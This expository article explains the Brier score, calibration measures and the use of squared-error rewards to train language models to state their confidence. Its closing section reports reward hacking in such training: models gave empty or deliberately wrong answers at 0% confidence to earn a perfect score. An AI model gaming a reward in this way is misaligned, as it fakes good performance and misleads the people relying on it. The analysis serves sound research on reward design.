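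Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error and the resolution are also differences between ordinary Brier scores. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, matching the observed frequency, the score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.22. Forecasting the base rate of 40% every time would have scored 0.24. The calibration error is the actual score minus the corrected score (0.22 − 0.20), and the resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score (0.24 − 0.20).

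Resolution is the more valuable of the two because, as Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. Users who know that this forecaster's 80% means 60% can correct the number themselves, but they still can't tell which three of the five cases will be events. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0 and 0.25, is entirely due to resolution.

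Resolution alone is no use to someone who takes the forecasts at face value. As Yates notes, perfect resolution only requires that cases with different outcomes never get the same forecast. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain before every wet day and 100% before every dry one has perfect resolution, but also a calibration error of 1 and the worst possible Brier score.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

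A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the stated probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example with 64 forecasts and 30 events.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
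| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The points at 0% and 100% are the furthest from the diagonal because the forecaster was too sure at both ends. Murphy's calibration error is 0.012, the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. The resolution is 0.061, the same average measured from a horizontal line at the base rate of 47%. With an uncertainty of 0.249, the Brier score is 0.199.

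Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the unsquared gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |qₖ − bₖ|

Here it is 5/64, or about 0.08. If the forecasts take many different values, researchers first sort them into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and qₖ is then the average forecast in bin k.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the forecasts rank the cases. It is the chance that, in a random pair of one case where the event happened and one where it did not, the first had the higher forecast. Ties count as half. Kolassa's table contains 30 × 34 = 1,020 such pairs, and the AUROC is 0.77. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that set off a false alarm, as the threshold for raising an alarm falls.

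AUROC measures only ranking, which ECE does not measure. The next table applies all three measures to the earlier ten cases, with different probabilities stated for the two groups of five.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 20% and 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 40% for both | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

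The forecaster in the third row states the base rate every time and has an ECE of 0, but the forecasts don't distinguish riskier cases from safer ones. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, can likewise keep its accuracy and reach an ECE of 0 while discarding all information about which of its answers are doubtful. The forecasts in the last row put the cases in the same order as those in the first two rows, so their AUROC is just as good, but the stated probabilities are far too low.

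Honest forecasts can even have a worse ECE than a constant forecast. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, runs simulations with a hundred questions, of which ten have a true probability of 5%, ten of 15%, and so on up to 95%. Someone who states all the true probabilities should expect an ECE of about 0.10, because the frequency in a group of ten seldom matches its probability exactly. Someone who says 50% every time should expect about 0.03, because chance variation largely averages out over a hundred cases. The honest forecaster does have the better expected Brier score, 0.17 against 0.25. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), the older calibration measures all share this defect, so ECE would be a poor target for a forecaster to optimize.

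*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that ECE can also jump when the forecasts hardly change. The forecaster who says 50% every day in the place where it rains every other day has an ECE of 0. If she instead says 50.1% before wet days and 49.9% before dry ones, and each value counts as its own group, her ECE rises to 0.499. Her Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.249.

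### The effect of bins and small samples

The choice of bins also changes the results. Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low. Narrow bins contain few cases each, so their frequencies are noisy. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) works out this trade-off mathematically, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the number of forecasts.

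Murphy's three terms can also fail to add up to the Brier score when a bin contains different forecasts. If all ten forecasts of 20% and 80% go into one bin, the average forecast is 50% and the frequency is 40%. The calibration error is then 0.01, the resolution 0 and the uncertainty 0.24, which gives a total of 0.25, although the score is still 0.22. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the missing amount is the variance of the forecasts inside each bin minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. Here that is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, which brings the total back to 0.22. They found that the usual three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when they used few bins for 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal.

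Small samples inflate both the calibration error and the resolution. A forecaster who states the true probabilities for Aldous's hundred questions has no real calibration error, but the ten groups will show an error of about 0.017 on average, because every chance deviation adds a positive square. An analyst would conclude that relabelling could improve the score from 0.168 to about 0.151, when no improvement is possible. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes this bias as a general feature of decompositions computed from a sample. If no two forecasts are equal, every group has one member and a frequency of 0 or 1, so relabelling appears to give a perfect score.

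One remedy is to estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does for the squared calibration error. The number of forecasts needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than the number itself. Another remedy is to let the data determine the bins, so that two analysts with the same data draw the same diagram, which ad hoc bins do not guarantee. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, merge neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. In Kolassa's table, this would combine the 0% and 25% groups, whose frequencies are 25% and 19%, into one group with a frequency of 21%.

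### Scores from different data

The uncertainty term makes raw scores from different data hard to compare. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. The disease is present in 10% of doctor A's patients and 45% of doctor B's. Doctor A scores 0.13 and doctor B scores 0.23. Stating the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and about 0.25 for B's. Doctor A therefore did worse than that simple rule and doctor B did slightly better, even though A has the better raw score.

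The Brier skill score makes this comparison directly:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (reference score)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones. With the base rate as the reference, A's skill is −0.44 and B's is 0.07. Brier's forecaster, who scored 0.19 against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%, has a skill of 0.55. Scores for language models need the same adjustment when the event is a correct answer, because the base rate is then the model's accuracy. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for programs that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In it, a program that only states the base rate would score 0.09 on a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 on one that is right half the time.

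The skill depends on the choice of reference. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature, using a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a skill of about 36% relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only about 23% relative to a simple rule based on the previous summer, which captures some of the warming trend.

Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that calculating the reference from the same outcomes also makes the skill score improper, except in the limit of a large sample. The same squared error lowers the skill score more when the base rate turns out to be far from 50%, because the reference score is smaller, and a forecaster can gain slightly by allowing for this. Taking the base rate from earlier data avoids the problem.

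Dividing by the reference score doesn't make different tournaments fully comparable either. *Who has the best probabilities?* notes that the division also rescales the penalty for errors. A ten-point error adds 0.01 to the expected score, which is 4% of the reference score when the base rate is 50% and 11% when the base rate is 10%.

Even when two populations have the same base rate, the better predictions can get the worse Brier score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows this with simulated patients. In one population, the true risks ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median score of 0.179. In another, the base rate was also 50% but the risks were closer to 50%, and predictions that exactly matched the true risks scored 0.200. The second score was worse because outcomes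 are harder to predict when the risks are closer to 50%.

Hoessly lists several other misreadings common in medicine. One is that a perfect model scores 0. A model that states every patient's true risk cannot score 0 unless all the risks are 0% or 100%, so an observed score of 0 more likely indicates an error. Another is that a low score proves good calibration. Overstating every patient's risk of osteoporosis by ten points gave a median score of 0.064, which looks good only because the disease is rare. A third is that a score close to the base-rate reference means the model is useless. Predicting each patient's true probability of smoking improved on that reference by only 0.026, a skill of about 13%, because smoking is hard to predict from the patients' characteristics. True probabilities can even score worse than the reference by chance, as they did in 6% of simulations with 300 patients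 whose risks lay between 0% and 20%.

### Rare events

If an event has a 1% base rate, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.01, and one who always says 1% scores 0.0099. Neither gives any warning of a particular event, yet both scores look excellent. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued on such grounds that meteorologists should stop using the score. In his main example, an event has a probability of 10%, one forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Their expected scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the first does better. Jewson calls the second forecast a reasonable attempt and the first a disaster, because it rules out something that happens one time in ten.

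He recommends the likelihood instead, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. Its logarithm is the total log score. A single event reduces the likelihood to zero for the first forecaster, who said 0%. Jewson writes that the second forecaster therefore wins in every sample, but this is only true of samples that contain an event. In 12% of series of twenty occasions, no event occurs and the first forecaster wins.

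A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.09 on average and beats both, so the example does not show that the Brier score rewards dishonesty. The dispute is about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Hoessly, who discusses the same example, shows that the forecast closer to the truth in percentage points always has the better expected score. That favors 0%, which is ten points away, over 25%, which is fifteen. Jewson compares them by ratio instead. Which ranking is right depends on who uses the forecasts. Among fruit growers whose thresholds for acting are evenly spread, a forecast of 0% misleads those with thresholds below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads the larger group with thresholds between 10% and 25%. If most users act on small chances, as people below a dam would, Jewson's ranking serves them better.

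Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log score partly from the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to what was observed, which excludes nothing for yes-or-no events. Benedetti also shows that for such events the Brier score is a second-order approximation to the log score. Expanding the log penalty around 50% gives

−ln q ≈ 2(1 − q)² + 0.19

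when the event happens. At q = 40% both sides are about 0.91 or 0.92. At q = 1% the left side is 4.61 and the right side only 2.15, so the approximation fails for exactly the forecasts that Jewson worries about.

Averaging over mixed questions creates a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates it with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and the log score together.

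Some forecasters deliberately overstate rare dangers. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says this may be justified for fog at airports, because missing an event has such serious consequences. Squared errors penalise over-forecasting heavily, and the centre suggests that the hit rate may be more useful. But a forecaster who warns of fog every day gets a perfect hit rate. If the forecasts are probabilities, the forecaster can report them honestly and the airport can get the same protection by acting at a lower probability.

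A proper score can also treat events and non-events differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes one for earthquakes that gives 1 − q in every period and adds ln q, which is negative, if an earthquake occurs. The expected score is highest when q = p. When an earthquake occurs, a forecaster who said one in a million loses 13.8 points, and one who said one in ten loses 2.3.

### How many forecasts it takes

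Luck affects every Brier score, and its effect is often larger than the difference between two forecasters. Suppose one forecaster states the true probability p and the other is always wrong by an amount d, which may be too high or too low. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by d². On a single question, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)), and averaging over N independent questions divides this by √N. The expected difference is therefore two standard errors when

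N = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With that many questions, the better forecaster comes out ahead about 98% of the time.

| True probability | Error of the worse forecaster | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 100 |
| 50% | 10 points | 400 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1 point | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 point | about 16,000 |

On 100 questions that each have a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points gets a better Brier score than a perfect forecaster about 16% of the time. The last row is realistic for earthquakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers a true probability of 0.1% in each of 2,000 to 20,000 cells, and recommends checking before the data arrive whether the expected number of observations would be enough to tell the forecasts apart.

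These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. On Aldous's hundred questions, a perfect forecaster beats one who is wrong by ten points in 87% of simulations. If each answered a separate set of a hundred questions with the same mix of probabilities, the perfect forecaster would score better only about 64% of the time.

It takes more data to show that a difference in scores is statistically significant than it does for the better forecaster to come out ahead. Metaculus Journal's *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated this with the log score and found that 100 questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Related questions require even more data. Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, shows that the usual confidence intervals are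 too narrow when successive outcomes and forecasts resemble each other, as they do in a spell of wet weather.

Luck has more influence on who wins a large tournament. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best contestants give nearly identical forecasts, so their scores are nearly identical too, while a few of the many less accurate ones happen to err in the direction of the outcomes. The effect weakens if nobody is close to the true probabilities. Aldous also concedes that real contestants' errors are not independent, as they are in his simulation, because real contestants read the same news. Niall MacKay, who wrote *Who has the best probabilities?*, won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002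 over 64 matches. By his rule of thumb, only a margin of more than 0.02 would have made it almost certain that he was the best forecaster, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

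## From a score for forecasts to a signal for training

We learn little about a forecaster from one outcome, but that outcome can still help train the forecaster, because training adds up small corrections from thousands of outcomes. The Brier score can supply these corrections in two ways. If a neural network computes the probability as a number, the squared error serves as a loss, which training minimizes. If a language model writes the probability as text, the negative of the squared error serves as a reward.

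### The squared error as a loss

Suppose a network takes an input x, such as a question with a proposed answer, and computes a probability q(x) that the answer is right. Each input in the training data has an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program computes the squared error (q(x) − y)² for each input in a batch. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the average squared error changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that average.

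Let p(x) be the share of cases with input x in which y is 1. The proof for a single event applies to each input separately, so the average loss at x is lowest when q(x) = p(x), the conditional probability that the answer is right given the input. Training requires only the outcomes y, not p(x) itself. In real data, few inputs occur more than once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. If it can't tell a hundred questions apart and 70 of the answers are right, its loss is lowest when it gives 70% for all of them.

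The result applies to data like the training data and does not guarantee calibration elsewhere. Gan, Lee and Kang (*SanSi*, 2026) used a loss that included the Brier score to train a decision model, a program that returns a probability for each of several listed options without writing any text. The larger of their two models had an ECE of 0.046 on new questions from the training sources, but 0.106 on harder or reworded versions. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (*Narrow Decision Models*, 2026) used a similar loss. On one set of test questions, their model's average confidence was 86.5%, but its accuracy was 67.8%. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number, fitted on separate data, cut the ECE from 0.188 to 0.033.

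### Slow learning from confident mistakes

A network's last step usually produces a number z that can take any value, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of this function is q(1 − q), so the gradient of the squared error with respect to z is

2(q − y)q(1 − q)

If y is 1 and the network outputs 1%, the error is almost as large as it can be, but the factor q(1 − q) makes the gradient tiny. The usual alternative is cross-entropy, which is the log score with its sign reversed. When y is 1, it equals −ln q, whose slope in q is −1/q. Multiplying this by q(1 − q) gives q − 1, so the small factor cancels. The gradient is q − y for either outcome. The table gives the size of both gradients when the event happened.

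| Probability the network gave | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.162 | 0.900 |
| 33% | 0.296 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.100 |

Under squared error, a network that gave 1% to an event that happened gets about the same correction as one that gave it 90%. A network that starts out confidently wrong can therefore stay wrong for a long time, even though the loss is still lowest at the true probability.

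Small gradients help when the label is wrong, because one bad example then has little influence. Gan and colleagues add the two losses together, as do Antunes and colleagues. The sum of two strictly proper rules is strictly proper, so this doesn't change the best output. Antunes and colleagues argue that cross-entropy strongly corrects confident mistakes and that the bounded squared error keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The second benefit is doubtful, because the sum still includes the cross-entropy term, which responds to a mislabelled example as strongly as before.

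### Two experiments from 2022

Before the Brier score was widely used as a reward for this purpose, two groups trained language models to estimate their own chance of being right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added an output to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained that output to predict whether the model could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The loss was cross-entropy, which is lowest for that question when the predicted probability of "I know" is two thirds.

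| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On story completion it gave low probabilities throughout and scored worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Training on all four tasks largely fixed this. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence as 0%, 10% and so on, but dropped the idea after early results showed no major gain.

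In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to write its confidence in its answers. They used about 10,000 questions on addition, subtraction and related tasks. For each type of question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and trained it to give that frequency as its confidence. In one version the model wrote a percentage, and in another it wrote one of five words. The five words worked very slightly better when they were arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", than when they formed a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

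The Brier score served only to evaluate the result. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the written percentages scored 0.220. That was well ahead of the best constant from the training data, which scored 0.341, but only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored. On multiplication and division, the written percentages scored 0.155, no better than the training-data constant's 0.153. The probability GPT-3 gave to the tokens of its answer did better, at 0.104.

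The labels were also crude. An easy product like 10 × 10 could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 usually failed to multiply two-digit numbers correctly. Lin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, and that they chose imitation because OpenAI's software made it easier.

### Rewarding a number that the model writes

The squared error of a written number has no useful gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Once the model has sampled "80%", its error is fixed at (0.8 − y)². But a small change in the parameters can change the probability of sampling "80%", and policy gradient methods adjust this probability.

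Let π(o) be the probability that the model writes response o, and R(o) the reward for it. The average reward is Σ π(o)R(o). The gradient of π(o) equals π(o) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇ Σ π(o)R(o) = Σ π(o) R(o) ∇ln π(o)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling some responses, computing the reward for each, multiplying that reward by the gradient of the response's log probability, and averaging the results. The simplest version of this method is REINFORCE, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises as raising the probability of actions in proportion to their reward.

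The estimate is correct on average but noisy. One source of noise is that Brier rewards are never positive, so the raw method lowers the probability of almost every response it draws, and good responses become more likely only because it lowers bad ones more. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward reduces this noise. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

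An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, avoids the second network by comparing responses to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
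3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage.
5. It raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, within limits that keep any single update small.

Suppose four responses correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital but state different confidences. Their rewards have a mean of −0.115 and a standard deviation of 0.096.

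| Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | 0.105 | 1.09 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.075 | 0.78 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.045 | −0.47 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.135 | −1.41 |

This group pushes the model towards higher confidence. If the answer had been wrong, the order would be reversed and the group would push confidence down. Over many questions on which the model is right 70% of the time, these pushes balance at 70% if each question counts equally. Dividing by the standard deviation can make questions count unequally. Subtracting the mean is safer. The mean includes each response's own reward, but Fan shows in *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) that for an ordinary reward this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G.

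GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. As *RePO* (2025) points out, all the advantages are zero if every response earns the same reward. If the model writes "90%" every time and its answers are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can also make the model more likely to write "60%" only if the model already writes it sometimes.

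### One consistent number

Before training, a model may write 50% in one response and 90% in the next, even with the same question and the same answer. Let m be the mean of its reports and v their variance. If the variation has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

The second term is the squared bias, and the third is the variance of the model's answers, which penalizes inconsistency. For p = 0.7, a model that always writes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. One that writes 50% half the time and 90% the other half has the right mean, but its variance of 0.04 raises the penalty to 0.25. Writing 80% every time would give a lower penalty, 0.22. A model that writes 100% in 70% of its responses and 0% in the rest also has the right mean, but its penalty is 0.42, twice the minimum.

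Training therefore favours one consistent number over a spread of numbers with the right average, but only when the variation carries no information. If the model writes 90% after answers that are usually right and 50% after answers that are often wrong, the variation is resolution and improves the score.

### ConfTuner

If the model chooses its confidence from a short list, there is no need to estimate the expected penalty by sampling. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, compute it exactly. After the model has answered a question, their program reads off the probability wᵢ that the model would write each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

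L = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Each number's squared error counts in proportion to the probability of writing it. This sum is the quantity that reinforcement learning would estimate by drawing numbers and scoring them. The gradients match too. If zᵢ is the raw score from which the network computes wᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ is

wᵢ [(y − i/100)² − L]

This compares each number's penalty with the average penalty L, as a policy gradient with a baseline does, but it covers all 101 numbers at once. The factor wᵢ also causes the same problem as the sigmoid, because numbers the model almost never writes gain probability very slowly.

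The expected loss is a weighted average of the expected penalties for the individual numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number closest to p, which has the smallest expected penalty. Even on a scale from 0 to 9, which Li and colleagues used for two of their models, rounding p to the nearest number adds at most about 0.003 to the expected penalty.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions take several steps to answer, with one response per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets not used in training.

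| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The rise in AUROC shows that the models did not simply learn to state their average accuracy every time. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231. Training also lowered Llama's accuracy on all five sets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

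P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence score. With Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but an ECE of 0.343. The model's token probabilities could already rank its answers about as well as ConfTuner, so ConfTuner mainly added a written confidence score that was better calibrated.

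The optimum can be hard to reach. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to questions about medical images and reports that the model's confidence collapsed towards 0% and 100%. It adds a second loss to prevent this. One possible cause is memorisation. If a model remembers which of its training answers were right, it minimises its loss by giving those answers 100% and the others 0%.

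ConfTuner's exact sum is practical because it covers only 101 possible endings to a response that the model has already written. Summing over all the reasoning that a model might write before its answer would be infeasible. Reinforcement learning only has to sample that reasoning, and the reward is then used to adjust the reasoning tokens as well as the final number.

### Sampling an answer instead of a number

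Sampling can also train the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose a model gives probability qₐ to each option a of a multiple-choice question, and let cₐ be 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program draws one option according to these probabilities and gives the reward cₐ − qₐ. The reward is 0.4 for a right option with a probability of 60%, and −0.3 for a wrong one with a probability of 30%.

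The policy gradient treats this reward as a fixed number. Since qₐ∇ln qₐ = ∇qₐ, the expected gradient is

Σₐ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (qₐ − cₐ)²

The last sum is Brier's original score over all the classes. So on average, sampling an option and rewarding it this way moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the Brier score fastest, with half the step. Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, who wrote the open decision model eve-rlcd.

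Holding qₐ fixed inside the reward matters. If the program also adjusted the parameters to raise the reward through qₐ, it would maximise a different quantity, which is highest when the reported probabilities are halfway between the true probabilities and equal ones. With two options and a true probability of 70% for one of them, the best report for that option would be 60%.

The reward depends only on whether the sampled option was right, so reinforcement learning suits data that show nothing more than that. Antunes and colleagues, whose model routes court letters to offices, note that sending a letter to one office shows whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. If the right option is known, the direct loss has the same optimum without the sampling noise, so they use it.

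Leaving out the −qₐ gives the ordinary correctness reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average is the probability of the right answer, which Fan splits into two parts:

q_right = ½[1 − Σₐ (qₐ − cₐ)²] + ½ Σₐ qₐ²

The first part increases as the Brier score falls. The second is half the chance that two sampled answers agree, and it grows as the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for 30%. The reward cₐ − qₐ leads it to answer A 70% of the time, which makes it right in 58% of cases. The correctness reward leads it to answer A every time, which makes it right in 70% of cases.

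Fan trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and a correctness reward, and the results were consistent with this. On 500 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 51.5% to 55.7%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 83.6%. Fan's alternative uses only the Brier part of the reward for most of the training, and the evidence for it so far comes from simulations.

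For open-ended questions, many different texts can express the same answer, so the program can't read qₐ directly. Fan estimates it as the share of the other responses in the group that give the same answer. Because each response also affects the estimates for the others, subtracting the group mean now brings back part of the term that rewards agreement, with a weight of 1/(G − 1), or one seventh for a group of eight. Fan derives a correction that removes this part.

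Someone who asks such a question usually wants the model to answer A every time and honestly report 70% confidence, rather than answer B in three responses out of ten. Training a model to do this requires one reward for the answer and another for the stated confidence, a combination known as RLCR.

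## Rewarding a correct answer and a calibrated confidence together

Training on the squared error alone can train a language model to give obviously wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0% receives a reward of 0, the maximum. The model can do this because it produces both the answer and the confidence.

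*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that already answered 63% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly. After more training with the squared error alone, the model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was a perfect 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four sets of questions, once with the squared error alone and once with the log score alone. Accuracy ended below 0.1% in every case.

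The correctness reward ignores the stated confidence, so the model has no reason to state an honest one. Researchers call training with this kind of reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). After RLVR, nearly all the confidences that Damani and colleagues' model stated on HotpotQA were between 90% and 100%. Its accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.37, the same ECE it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

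Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results are mixed. Before RLVR, the model answered 39.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.53. RLVR lowered the ECE there because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### The RLCR reward

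Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, adds the two rewards together:

y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with confidence q receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q². For example, "Canberra, 80%" receives 0.96 if Canberra is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

The average of y is p, and the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore

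p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

This line proves both parts of the theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, because it makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², which increases with the answer's chance of being right, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but that is now less than the expected reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

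An "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, so it can't earn more than 0 either. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average. RLCR therefore trains a model to guess and to state its confidence in the guess, and the user decides whether to rely on it. On a test question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLVR model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, and its output mentioned that the person was not well known in oceanography.

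### How much the squared error can count

A designer who cares more about calibration might give the squared error a larger weight, w. The honest expected reward is then

p − wp(1 − p) = p(1 − w + wp)

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% earns 0. If w is greater than 1, the bracket is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/w, so the wrong answer has the higher expected reward. With a weight of 2, the model should deliberately answer wrong whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. With a weight of 5, the threshold is 80%. The largest weight that never favors a deliberately wrong answer is 1, which RLCR uses.

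The same limit follows from the more general requirement that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under a proper rule, the expected reward for honestly reporting a probability p is a convex function of p, and its slope is the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at that confidence. For RLCR this difference is 2q, which is never negative. With weight w it is 1 − w + 2wq, which is negative near q = 0 if w exceeds 1. The slope of a convex curve is smallest at its left end, so a designer only has to check confidences close to 0. Tan and colleagues prove this for all smooth pairs of rewards, including ones in which the bonus for a right answer depends on the stated confidence.

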